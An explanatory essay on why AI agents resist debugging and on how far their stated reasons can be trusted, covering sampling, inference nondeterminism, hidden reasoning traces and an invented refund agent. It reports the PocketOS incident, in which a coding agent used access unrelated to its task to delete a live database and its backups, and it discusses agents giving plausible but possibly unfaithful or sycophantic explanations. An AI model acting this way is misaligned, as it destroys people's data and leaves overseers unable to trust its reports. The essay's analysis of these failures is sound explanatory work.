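# Why AI agents cannot be debugged like ordinary software, and how to check the reasons they give

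## Debuggers, language models and agents

Debugging means finding out why a computer program did what it did, usually because the result was wrong, and then correcting it. Programmers do this with tools called debuggers, which stop a running program at a chosen line and display the values in its memory. An AI agent is software too, but most of its behaviour comes from a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using billions of numbers learned from data. Ordinary code around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file or paying out money.

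When asked why it did something surprising, an agent can give a fluent reason, but that reason may not describe what produced the action. Checking whether it does is much harder than finding the cause of unexpected behavior in ordinary code.

### A debugger at work

In this invented example, a shop refunds an order older than 30 days only if the carrier has marked the parcel lost. A programmer could write the rule as five lines of Python. The function refunds every newer order, a simplification that keeps it short.

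```
1  def decide(age_days, carrier_status):
2      late = age_days > 30
3      if late and carrier_status != "lost":
4          return "refuse"
5      return "refund"
```

The function has two inputs: the age of the order in days and the carrier's status for the parcel. Line 2 works out whether the order is late. Line 3 tests whether the order is late and the status is not "lost" (`!=` means "is not equal to"). If both are true, line 4 refuses the refund. Otherwise the program skips to line 5 and grants it.

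Suppose the function has just approved a refund on a 41-day-old order, and somebody at the shop wants to know why. The programmer sets a breakpoint, which marks a line where the program must pause, and runs the function again on the same order. At the pause, the programmer can read the current value of every variable (variable inspection) and then run the program one line at a time (stepping). Here is roughly how a session looks in *pdb*, Python's built-in debugger, with a breakpoint on line 2. The programmer types what follows each `(Pdb)`.

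```
> refund.py(2)decide()
-> late = age_days > 30
(Pdb) args
age_days = 41
carrier_status = 'lost'
(Pdb) next
> refund.py(3)decide()
-> if late and carrier_status != "lost":
(Pdb) p late
True
(Pdb) next
> refund.py(5)decide()
-> return "refund"
```

The command `args` prints the inputs, `next` runs the current line and stops at the following one, and `p` prints a value. Execution went from line 3 straight to line 5, skipping the refusal, so line 3 determined the outcome. Because the order was late, the outcome depended entirely on the carrier's status, which was "lost".

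The programmer can also use the debugger to pause the program at line 3, change `carrier_status` to "in transit" and let it continue. This time it goes to line 4 and refuses the refund, so the shop knows that there would have been no refund without the carrier's report. The shop also knows that a rude or threatening message from the customer played no part inside this function, because neither input is a message.

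### Answers computed from the execution

The weakness of breakpoints is that the programmer must first guess where to put them. In studies of people programming in Alice, a teaching environment for building animated 3D worlds, half of all errors came from false assumptions the programmers had made while tracking down earlier errors (Ko and Myers, *Designing the Whyline*, 2004). The paper presents the Whyline, a tool that removes some of the guessing by adding a "why" button to Alice. The programmer presses it, picks a question from a menu of things that did or could have happened, and gets a diagram of the events responsible.

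One participant, whom the paper calls Ellen, was building a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he did not. She chose the question "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" and the Whyline showed that the resizing had been blocked because a variable named `isEaten` was true. It also showed the event that had set this value. Pac had already eaten the big dot, and Ellen's own code prevented him from shrinking after that. Without the tool, she might have looked for a bug that did not exist.

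The Whyline computes the diagram from a record of what the program did. While the program runs, Alice records each time a property gets a value and each time the code uses that value. The Whyline works backwards through this record from the event in question and keeps only the steps on which the event depended. The record also shows when the programmer's premise is false, for example when the button's action did run but had no visible effect. If nothing in the code could ever have triggered the event, an analysis of the code shows this.

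To test the Whyline, Ko and Myers gave nine people 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game to six specifications. Four used Alice alone, and five used Alice with the Whyline. Six identical debugging situations happened to arise in both groups, and in those the Whyline cut diagnosis time by an average factor of 7.8. In one, the code included an instruction to resize Pac to zero, which Alice ignores. Finding the problem took 330 seconds without the Whyline and 38 with it. The Whyline group also completed about 40% more of the specifications. The sample was tiny, and the researchers kept improving the tool between sessions, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

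A later version of the Whyline, which worked from a recording of a finished run, could handle programs of professional size. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) compared it with a conventional breakpoint debugger. Twenty master's students in software engineering, ten using each tool, worked on two real bugs in a 150,000-line application that none of them knew. On the easier bug, all ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the others. On the harder bug, four Whyline users succeeded and none of the others did. Neither group could edit the program, which many programmers rely on when debugging, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the Whyline's advantage.

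The tool was good at leading people to the faulty code but much worse at helping them understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the tool's answers, which trace causes but include no information about what the program's makers intended. Someone who asks why a program did something may want to know what caused the output or whether the output was right, and the execution alone shows only what caused it.

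### How a language model produces text

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, describes how a language model processes its input. The model first cuts the input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. It then replaces each token with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, from 12 to more than 100 in current models, and each layer recalculates the numbers. Part of each layer mixes information between tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "deposited money".

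A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The model learns its weights in training, by predicting the next token in trillions of tokens of text, with a small adjustment to the weights each time to make the correct token more probable. No programmer chose the weights' values or decided which patterns in language they should capture, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from the weights and the text it is processing, as it produces each token. They therefore differ from one text to another.

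After its last layer, the model turns the final numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and the rest to thousands of other tokens.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) illustrates the arithmetic with a hypothetical model that has a vocabulary of three words and receives the input "The dog chased". The last layer gives each possible next word a score: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn these scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each result by their sum, 11.22. The probabilities are 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car".

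The next word is then drawn at random with those odds, which is called sampling. The draw produces "cat" about two times in three and "car" about one time in ten. The drawn word is added to the end of the input, and the whole computation runs again for the next one, until the draw produces a special "stop" token or the text reaches its maximum length.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. The model divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its formula.) A model can instead always take the most likely token, but the text then tends to be dull and repetitive, so most models sample. As a result, the same input can give different outputs on different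 runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts this nondeterminism with the repeatability of traditional software.

### From model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can also act through tools. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) divides an agent into the language model, the tools, and the agent program, which is the software that sends text to the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. A tool call is a request from the model for the agent program to do something.

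*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as seen by an engineer on OpenAI's programming agent Codex. For example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent program sends the model a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the user's computer and the request. The model outputs a tool call, in this case a command to display the README. The agent program runs the command, adds the tool call and the file's contents to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for its next output. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

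The context is all the text the model is given when it decides its next step. In Codex, the agent program resends the accumulated history with every request, so the context grows with each turn of the loop. Each model has a maximum context length, called the context window. When a Codex session gets too long, the agent program replaces the history with a shorter version, so late in a long run the context may hold a condensed account of what happened early on. Long runs are common in software work. Hutter and Pradel cite a study in which the average run was between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent.

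### The refund case

The invented shop now uses an agent instead of the five-line function to handle refunds. The refund rule is the same, but it is now a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent has tools for looking up an order, querying the carrier and issuing a refund.

A customer writes that a $480 order placed 41 days ago never arrived. The customer wants a refund and will otherwise ask the bank to reverse the card payment, which is called a chargeback. The agent's run has five steps.

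| Step | What the agent does | What this adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the message | The complaint and the chargeback threat |
| 2 | Looks up the order | $480, 41 days old |
| 3 | Queries the carrier | "lost" |
| 4 | Issues the refund | Confirmation of the payment |
| 5 | Replies to the customer | The text of the reply |

Afterwards, a shop employee asks the agent why it issued the refund. The agent answers that the carrier had marked the parcel as lost.

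The answer agrees with the rule, and the carrier did return "lost" at step 3. But the model generated this answer after the refund had gone through, using the same token-by-token process that produced the refund, so the employee cannot treat it as the kind of answer the debugger gave about line 3.

The case is awkward because of the context at step 4. The old function received only an age and a status. The model received the carrier's status along with the order's price, the customer's complaint and the threat. All of it went into the computation that produced the tool call, and any of it may have affected the result. Perhaps the word "lost" decided it, as the rule requires, or perhaps the threat would have been enough and the carrier's report happened to support the same action. The record of the five steps would look the same in both cases, and the explanation might too.

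The cause of the refund makes no difference to this customer, since the shop owed the money. It matters for the next one, who threatens a chargeback over a 41-day-old parcel that the carrier lists as in transit. Ko and Myers had a tool that could find the cause of an output but not determine whether the output was right. The shop knows that the refund was right but not what caused it. It doesn't know whether the agent would still have refunded the $480 if the carrier had returned anything other than "lost".

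## Why breakpoints and stepping fail inside a model, and where they still work

To explain a decision, the shop could pause its old five-line function at line 3. A programmer who tries the same with the agent at step 4, when the model produces the tool call that pays the customer, faces four obstacles that people often conflate. No line or variable in the model represents the refund rule. The model performs too many operations to follow one at a time. Nobody knows what the intermediate values should be. And if the model runs on another company's servers, the shop cannot access those values and may not get the same output twice.

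A company that runs its own copy of a model can solve the problems of access and repeatability. But the numbers inside the model still have no names, there are still an enormous number of them, and there are no expected values to check them against.

### Numbers without names

Breakpoints do work in an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, lets a programmer attach a function to any layer and calls it whenever the layer finishes. If the function opens *pdb*, the model stops there. Here is roughly what the shop's programmer would write to pause a model near the middle of its 80 layers, followed by the session at the pause, with invented output.

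```
def pause(layer, inputs, output):
    breakpoint()

model.layers[40].register_forward_hook(pause)
```

```
(Pdb) p output.shape
torch.Size([1, 2000, 8192])
(Pdb) p output[0, -1, :5]
tensor([ 0.0137, -0.4219,  1.0625, -0.0889,  0.2451])
```

The first command prints the size of the layer's output, which covers one request with 2,000 tokens of context and 8,192 numbers for each token, or about 16 million numbers. The second prints the first five numbers for the last token. The programmer can also read or change any of the others, so the debugger itself works as well here as it did on the refund function.

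In the old function, somebody had named a variable `late`, so a programmer could read its value and learn whether the order was late. The model's context contains the 30-day rule and the figure 41, and the model may well compute somewhere that the order is late, but no activation is labelled `late`. An activation usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, each of which is usually spread over many activations. The 1.0625 in the printout might go up for late parcels, legal language and recipes. Researchers have methods for giving activations a meaning, described in the section on the model's internal activity, but they have to argue for the meanings they find.

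Stepping through the code doesn't help either. When the old function granted the refund, execution skipped line 4, which explained the result. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and in most models the same lines run in the same order for every token, so a programmer would see the same path whether the model was about to grant the refund or refuse it.

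### Stepping at full scale

A model with 70 billion weights uses each weight roughly once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 140 billion operations per token and 140 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At one operation per second, stepping through the answer would take more than four million years. This is an underestimate because it leaves out reading the context and mixing information between tokens. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion, so stepping through an answer of the same length would take about 1.4 million years.

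These figures make stepping through a model look less practical than it is. Ordinary programs also execute billions of instructions per second, and nobody steps through all of them. Programmers run a whole function at once and look at what it returns. They could treat each of a model's layers the same way. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, they would pause 80,000 times, which would take about 22 hours at one pause per second.

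Stepping through a model's layers is less informative than stepping through a program's functions. A programmer who steps over a function called `is_late` knows what it was supposed to do and has one returned value to check. After stepping over layer 40, the programmer has another 8,192 numbers for the newest token and no description of what the layer was supposed to do. The quantity of numbers would matter much less if the model's parts had descriptive names.

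### No expected value

A debugger helps because the programmer can recognise a wrong value. For a 41-day-old order, `late` should be True, so if *pdb* printed False, the fault would have to be in line 2.

Nobody can say whether 1.0625 is too high, because training sets a target only for the next token, not for the activations that produce it. Many different sets of activations can lead to the same token. The programmer could record the activations for two versions of the context, one in which the carrier returns "lost" and one in which it returns "in transit", and subtract one set from the other. The result would show where the two computations differ, but not which differences affected the refund or whether either computation went wrong.

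The model's output is easier to judge than its internal activations. The shop knows its own refund rule, so it can check the agent's behaviour against that rule without knowing what layer 40 should contain.

### What users of hosted models can reach

Many companies don't have a copy of the model their agent uses. They send the context to the model's developer over the internet and receive text back. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for software that sends requests to the company's Claude models, lists 19 settings. A programmer can use them to limit the answer's length, supply instructions, describe tools and choose the effort level, but none returns activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. The sample response contains the text, the reason the model stopped and token counts.

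The list also has no temperature or seed setting. A seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates "random" draws, so the same seed produces the same draws. An older version of Anthropic's reference included a temperature setting, with a warning that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that disappeared with Claude Opus 4.7.

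OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only its best effort to make responses repeatable. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, there is "a small chance" that responses differ even when the seed, the other settings and an identifier for the server configuration all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same setting on Microsoft's cloud service, calls some variation under the same conditions "not uncommon". One user later complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI was phasing the setting out of one interface and had left it out of another.

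### Why identical requests get different outputs

A model's outputs vary between runs even at temperature 0, when it always takes the most probable token, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed should remove only the variation that comes from sampling.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the consequence with a sum anyone can try in Python.

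```
>>> (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20
0.0
>>> 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)
0.1
```

Here `1e20` means 1 followed by 20 zeros. Adding 0.1 to it exactly would take 22 digits, but Python keeps only about 16, so it rounds the result back to `1e20` and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second version, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The correct sum is always 0, but the computer produced 102 different results.

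A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so its results depend on the order of addition. That order depends on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests in a batch because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model are most efficient that way. The software then divides the additions among the GPU's processing units to suit the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a GPU that has two processing units and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. When there is only one request, the software splits the sum so that neither unit sits idle. One unit adds *a* and *b*, the other adds *c* and *d*, and the GPU combines the two results. When there are four requests, each unit has enough work without splitting, so it adds whole lists from left to right. The effect can be seen with the numbers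 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 on an imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits.

| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Intermediate results | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) | 1,230 and 8 | 1,240 |
| 4 | ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* | 1,230, then 1,230 | 1,230 |

The exact answer is 1,242. Adding the 4s to 1,230 one at a time leaves the total at 1,230, because each 4 is too small to change the third digit and is rounded away. But if two of them are added together first, they make 8, which is enough to round the total up to 1,240.

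The model's calculations are repeatable as long as the whole batch is the same. The results vary because a user controls only one request in the batch and can't predict how many other people will be using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last digit. This counts against a common explanation for the variation, which is that a GPU's many units finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive.

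Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect because they are too small to change which token scores highest. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, first one at a time and then on a server receiving six requests per second. The two versions of each 512-token answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first different token, they matched at almost no positions, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

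Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the parts of the software that change the order of addition with versions that always use the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

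The experiment covers one prompt and one model, and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Other differences have more serious effects. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which task scores differed by up to 70% between the best and worst of repeated runs, even though the settings should have made the runs identical. A small difference can also change what an agent does. If the refund agent were almost evenly balanced between paying and refusing, the number of other customers on the server could determine which it did.

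### The price of repeatability

Using the same order of addition for every batch is slower because the fastest order varies between batches. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in the usual way. With the fixed order it took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to one component. The company had made little effort to optimise its version.

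The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Both teams are presenting faster alternatives, so they have some interest in making the existing method look slow, but Thinking Machines Lab's own figures also show a slowdown.

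Gond and colleagues instead generate text at full speed, then recompute it in fixed-size blocks so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. Zhao and colleagues add dummy requests to every batch until it reaches a standard size. In one of their measurements, one generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with the dummy requests.

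Two widely used programs for serving open-weight models, vLLM and SGLang, now include a repeatable mode that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode still in beta in 2026, and lists the supported hardware and several dozen models on which vLLM's developers have tested it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. Both work with sampling as well as at temperature 0, if the user supplies the same seed. Somebody running a model on their own machine may have a simpler option. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a local model with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly when it handles only one request at a time.

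None of this guarantees the same output on a different machine. Zhao and colleagues promise identical results only with the same weights, settings, hardware and software, because a new GPU or a software update can change the arithmetic. A team that wants to repeat a March run in October would have to preserve all four.

Repeatability reproduces an output but doesn't show what caused it. If the shop ran its agent in a repeatable mode and sent it the context from step 4 a thousand times, the shop would get a thousand refunds and still not know whether the carrier's report or the chargeback threat was responsible. If it then asked the agent for its reason each time, with the same wording, it would get a thousand identical statements about the lost parcel, which would be no better supported than one. Repeatability can also hide how close the decision was. At temperature 0, a model that gives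 the refund a probability of 51% will issue it every time, just like a model that gives it 99%.

The shop gains a fixed baseline, so if it changes one fact in the context and the decision changes, it can rule out server load as the cause.

### Ordinary software that resists tracing

The contrast with ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. Ko and Myers found that a breakpoint debugger often isn't enough there either, and some bugs disappear when a programmer looks for them.

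Suppose a customer of the invented shop clicks the refund button twice, which starts two copies of an ordinary refund program. Each copy checks whether the shop has already refunded the order and, if not, pays the refund. Usually the first copy pays before the second checks, so the second stops. Occasionally both check before either has paid, and the customer receives $960 for a $480 order. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the timing of the two copies. If a programmer sets a breakpoint before the check and lets the copies continue one at a time, the first will always have paid before the second checks, so the double refund won't occur while the programmer is looking for it.

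vLLM's repeatable mode has itself produced a bug of this elusive kind. A blogger, monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes an automatic test that sends the same prompt through the software in two ways. In one, the model produces one token at a time. In the other, a smaller model guesses ahead and the main model checks four tokens at once. The two outputs should match, but on one type of GPU they sometimes didn't, while on other hardware the test passed. One vLLM developer could not reproduce the failure after switching off part of the software that schedules the work, which suggested a timing bug. Another suspected the repeatable mode, and monishver11's title for the investigation calls the problem a "Batch Invariance Failure".

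Ordinary software doesn't always repeat itself, and pausing it can change what it does, so the remaining difference from a model is in what a programmer can find. The programmer who tracks down the double refund can point to the gap between the check and the payment, say what should have happened there, and make sure only one copy at a time can run both steps. A complete record of every activation in step 4 would be just as exact as a record of the two copies, but it would contain no equivalent of the check and the payment.

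### Breakpoints between an agent's steps

Much of an agent is ordinary software, and breakpoints still work there. A programmer can attach a debugger like *pdb* to the agent program, but it will mostly show details such as how the program contacts the model's server. Hutter and Pradel's AgentStepper is a debugger that works with the agent's steps instead of lines of code. It can pause an agent before and after the agent program calls the model or runs a tool. At each pause, the user can read and edit what is about to pass between the program and the model or tool, for example by rewriting the model's tool call or replacing a tool's result. Connecting AgentStepper to three existing programming agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

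Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper on twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used it, and six read the agents' logs in an ordinary code editor. In two of the tasks, an agent had failed because of a bug in its agent program, and participants had 12 minutes to find it. In one task, the agent's changes never reached the files it was repairing, although the agent's own tool reported success. In the other, the agent could not connect to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run its tests. People with logs found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts (17%), and people with AgentStepper found it in 6 of 10 (60%), excluding one user who already knew the two agents.

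In the remaining task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck making the same edit over and over. The questions asked what the agent was trying to do, what it changed and how the results of one step influenced the next. The median score was 64% with logs and 67% with AgentStepper.

The sample is too small for either result to be strong evidence. Hutter and Pradel describe the difference on both bug tasks as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. On each task, one of six people succeeded with logs and three of five with AgentStepper. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in five. The participants also worked on recorded runs the researchers had loaded in advance, so the study didn't test pausing a live agent. Hutter and Pradel credit the improvement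 to the display, which shows each file change and summarises each event in a sentence. A language model writes those sentences, so a careful user has to check them too.

Still, both results are what we would expect given the obstacles. The bugs were in ordinary code, and there was a correct result to compare with, since a successful edit should have changed the file. Showing people the file was enough to expose the mismatch. A clearer view of the same events barely improved people's understanding of the run. Neither part of the study could establish why the model chose one action over another, because AgentStepper shows only the model's inputs and outputs.

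A breakpoint before each payment would let an employee compare the refund agent's tool call with the carrier's report and stop a wrong refund before the money left. But by then the model has already made its choice. Shah makes this point with a similar support agent, where the step that issues a refund usually just carries out a decision from an earlier step. An earlier breakpoint would be closer to the choice but still wouldn't show how the model made it. At the pause before the model's call in step 4, the employee would see a context containing both the word "lost" and the chargeback threat. At the next pause, the employee would see a finished request to pay $480.

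## What an agent's account of its reasons is based on

The refund agent's answer, that the carrier had marked the parcel lost, is one of several texts people treat as an agent's reason. These texts are written at different times, sometimes by different models, and the model that writes one may no longer have the information another was based on.

### Three accounts of one refund

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it acts or answers. The model's provider may show users only a summary of the trace. An after-the-fact explanation is what the model writes when someone later asks why it acted. For the invented refund, the trace, summary and explanation might look like this.

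| Account | Who writes it, and when | Invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The agent's model, before the refund | "41 days, so past the limit. Carrier has it as lost. Customer goes to the bank if we refuse. Refund it." |
| Summary of the trace | The provider's summariser, moments later | "I checked the order's age and the carrier's status, then decided to issue the refund." |
| After-the-fact explanation | The agent's model, after the employee's question | "I issued the refund because the carrier had marked the parcel as lost." |

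None of these contradicts the others, but the chargeback threat appears only in the trace. An employee who saw only the summary or the explanation would not learn that the model had written about the threat.

The trace is also the only one of the three that could have affected the refund. Once the model has written "Carrier has it as lost", those words are part of the context and help determine the tool call. The model wrote its explanation after the refund had been made. The trace is therefore better evidence, but it is still not a complete list of causes, because the customer's message can also influence the call directly, in ways that don't appear in the trace.

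Some agents also write "progress updates", which users can easily mistake for reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reference page on how Claude models reason, describes these as short notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching. The refund agent might write, "The carrier lists the parcel as lost, so I'm issuing the refund." Under one display setting, summaries of these notes and of the reasoning arrive in the same format, so the shop's software cannot distinguish them.

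There may also be no reasoning trace. Claude Opus 4.6 reasons before answering only if the programmer switches this on. Even then, the model can skip it for a simple request, and an easy refund might well count as one.

### What users can see

The largest providers do not release the raw trace. OpenAI provides a readable summary only if the programmer requests one, and so does Anthropic for models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement as of mid-2026, in which the user's software always receives an encrypted version of the reasoning and sometimes a readable summary.

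Companies hide their models' reasoning partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which is training another model on a stronger model's output without permission. The restriction is fairly recent, since Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 as a model that showed its reasoning. People who run an open-weight reasoning model themselves can still read all of its reasoning, because it is part of the model's output.

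A reader can easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for a transcript. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a programmer asks a model for the capital of France, and the model answers in one sentence. The summary of its reasoning is four sentences long and written in the first person. It describes thinking about adding a hint of Parisian charm, then deciding to keep the answer direct. A reader couldn't tell from the wording that this is a summary.

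Anthropic says that a different model writes its summaries and that they preserve the key ideas. Users cannot check this without the full reasoning trace, but they can estimate how much is missing because providers charge for all of it. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens separately, and it ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If the refund agent used 6,000 reasoning tokens and the summary is two sentences long, the summariser left out nearly all of the text, possibly including the chargeback threat.

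Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't get around the restriction. Several recent Claude models may refuse the request. If a model complies, the user can't compare the text with the original reasoning.

### Whether the model still has its earlier reasoning

When the employee asks about the refund, the trace from step 4 may still be in the context. If it is, the model can read what it wrote at the time. If not, the model has to infer a likely reason from only the messages, tool calls and results, much as a stranger reading the log would, even though it answers in the first person.

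The three companies' documentation gives different defaults for different models. The table applies only when the model produced a trace.

| Models | Readable text | Is earlier reasoning in the context when the user asks a new question? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | Summary on request | Yes, by default |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | Summary on request, on models that support it | No, by default |
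| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Summary on request | Yes, by default |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Summary | Yes, by default |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Summary | No, by default |
| Google's Gemini 3 models | Optional summary | Only if the agent program sends the encrypted reasoning back |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 keep their reasoning while they work through a series of tool calls, but when the user sends a new message, Anthropic's servers remove the reasoning from earlier turns. The employee's question, "Why did you issue the refund?", is a new message, so the model starts its answer without the reasoning it wrote before issuing the refund.

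Newer models can lose their reasoning too. The agent program has to send the encrypted reasoning back with each request, as Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* explains for Gemini. If the shop switches to a different model before asking for the agent's reasons, the new model may not be able to read the old one's reasoning. OpenAI removes the reasoning when a conversation moves between model families, and switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 has the same effect.

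For some Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If an outside investigator loaded the shop's records into a separate account, Anthropic would drop the earlier reasoning without an error message, and the investigator would be questioning a model that lacks it. Editing an earlier message can also make reasoning unusable, which affects anyone who wants to change a fact in the history and then ask the model about it.

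The facts may also be missing from the model's context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that removes old tool results once the context passes 100,000 tokens. By default, it keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with a placeholder. The refund run is too short to trigger this, but it could happen if the agent dealt with customers all day in one session and the employee asked in the evening about a refund from the morning. The model could then see that it had queried the carrier but not what the carrier had returned.

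The model could still answer that the parcel was lost, because the shop's rule allows a late refund only in that case. It would be inferring the carrier's report from the rule and the payment, so it might give the same answer if the carrier had returned "in transit". The employee could easily miss this, because the shop's software keeps the full history, including the result the model can no longer see.

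An agent program can also summarize the whole history, as Codex does in long sessions. In Anthropic's example, a summary of 2,000 or 3,000 tokens replaces a context of nearly 100,000. When the model later explains an early decision, it can rely only on that summary.

A programmer can check for some of these losses. OpenAI's API responses show whether the model could use reasoning from earlier turns, and they can list which pieces OpenAI removed and why. Anthropic's API responses show how many tool results and turns of reasoning its context editing has cleared. An employee using the agent through an ordinary chat window is unlikely to see any of this.

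Even with everything still in the context, the explanation is new text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This seems slightly too strong. To answer the employee, the model has to process the earlier text, and each new token can draw on the activations for it. But nothing guarantees that the words it then produces describe those activations. (The section on the model's internal activity covers experiments on whether models can report them.)

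Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that models tend to agree with the people they talk to. If an employee asks "You refunded it because the parcel was lost, right?", the agent will probably say yes, whether or not that was the reason.

### The PocketOS confession

In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found a way to access the company's cloud storage that was unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume that also held the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

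The founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. It produced what he called a written confession, which listed the safety rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had decided on its own to delete the volume to "fix" the credentials problem. Crane published parts of the text, and the press reported on it under headlines such as HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Crane took the confession as evidence that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own, had failed at the same time.

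Parts of the confession are much better supported than others. Crane said that the rules the agent listed were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project rules, so the model was probably quoting from its context. It could do that whether or not the rules had affected its decision. A log of the run could confirm the agent's statements that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it hadn't read the storage provider's documentation.

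The agent's stated motive is harder to verify. The credentials problem came shortly before the deletion, so "I did it to fix the problem" is the obvious explanation, and a model with no memory of its reasoning would give it from the log alone. The confession's claim that the agent guessed is no easier to verify, because the log might look the same whether the model wrongly concluded that the volume belonged only to the test environment or never considered the question.

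Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models that keep their earlier reasoning. But reasoning is off by default on that model, so the confession could have drawn on a reasoning trace only if Cursor had switched reasoning on and sent the trace back. The question may also have shaped the answer, since somebody who has just lost a database is likely to ask in an accusing tone, and a list of broken rules is a natural reply to that.

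Crane's most useful complaints were about dangers that didn't depend on the agent's motive. The agent had found access that allowed it to delete the volume, and the storage provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

### Experiments with planted hints

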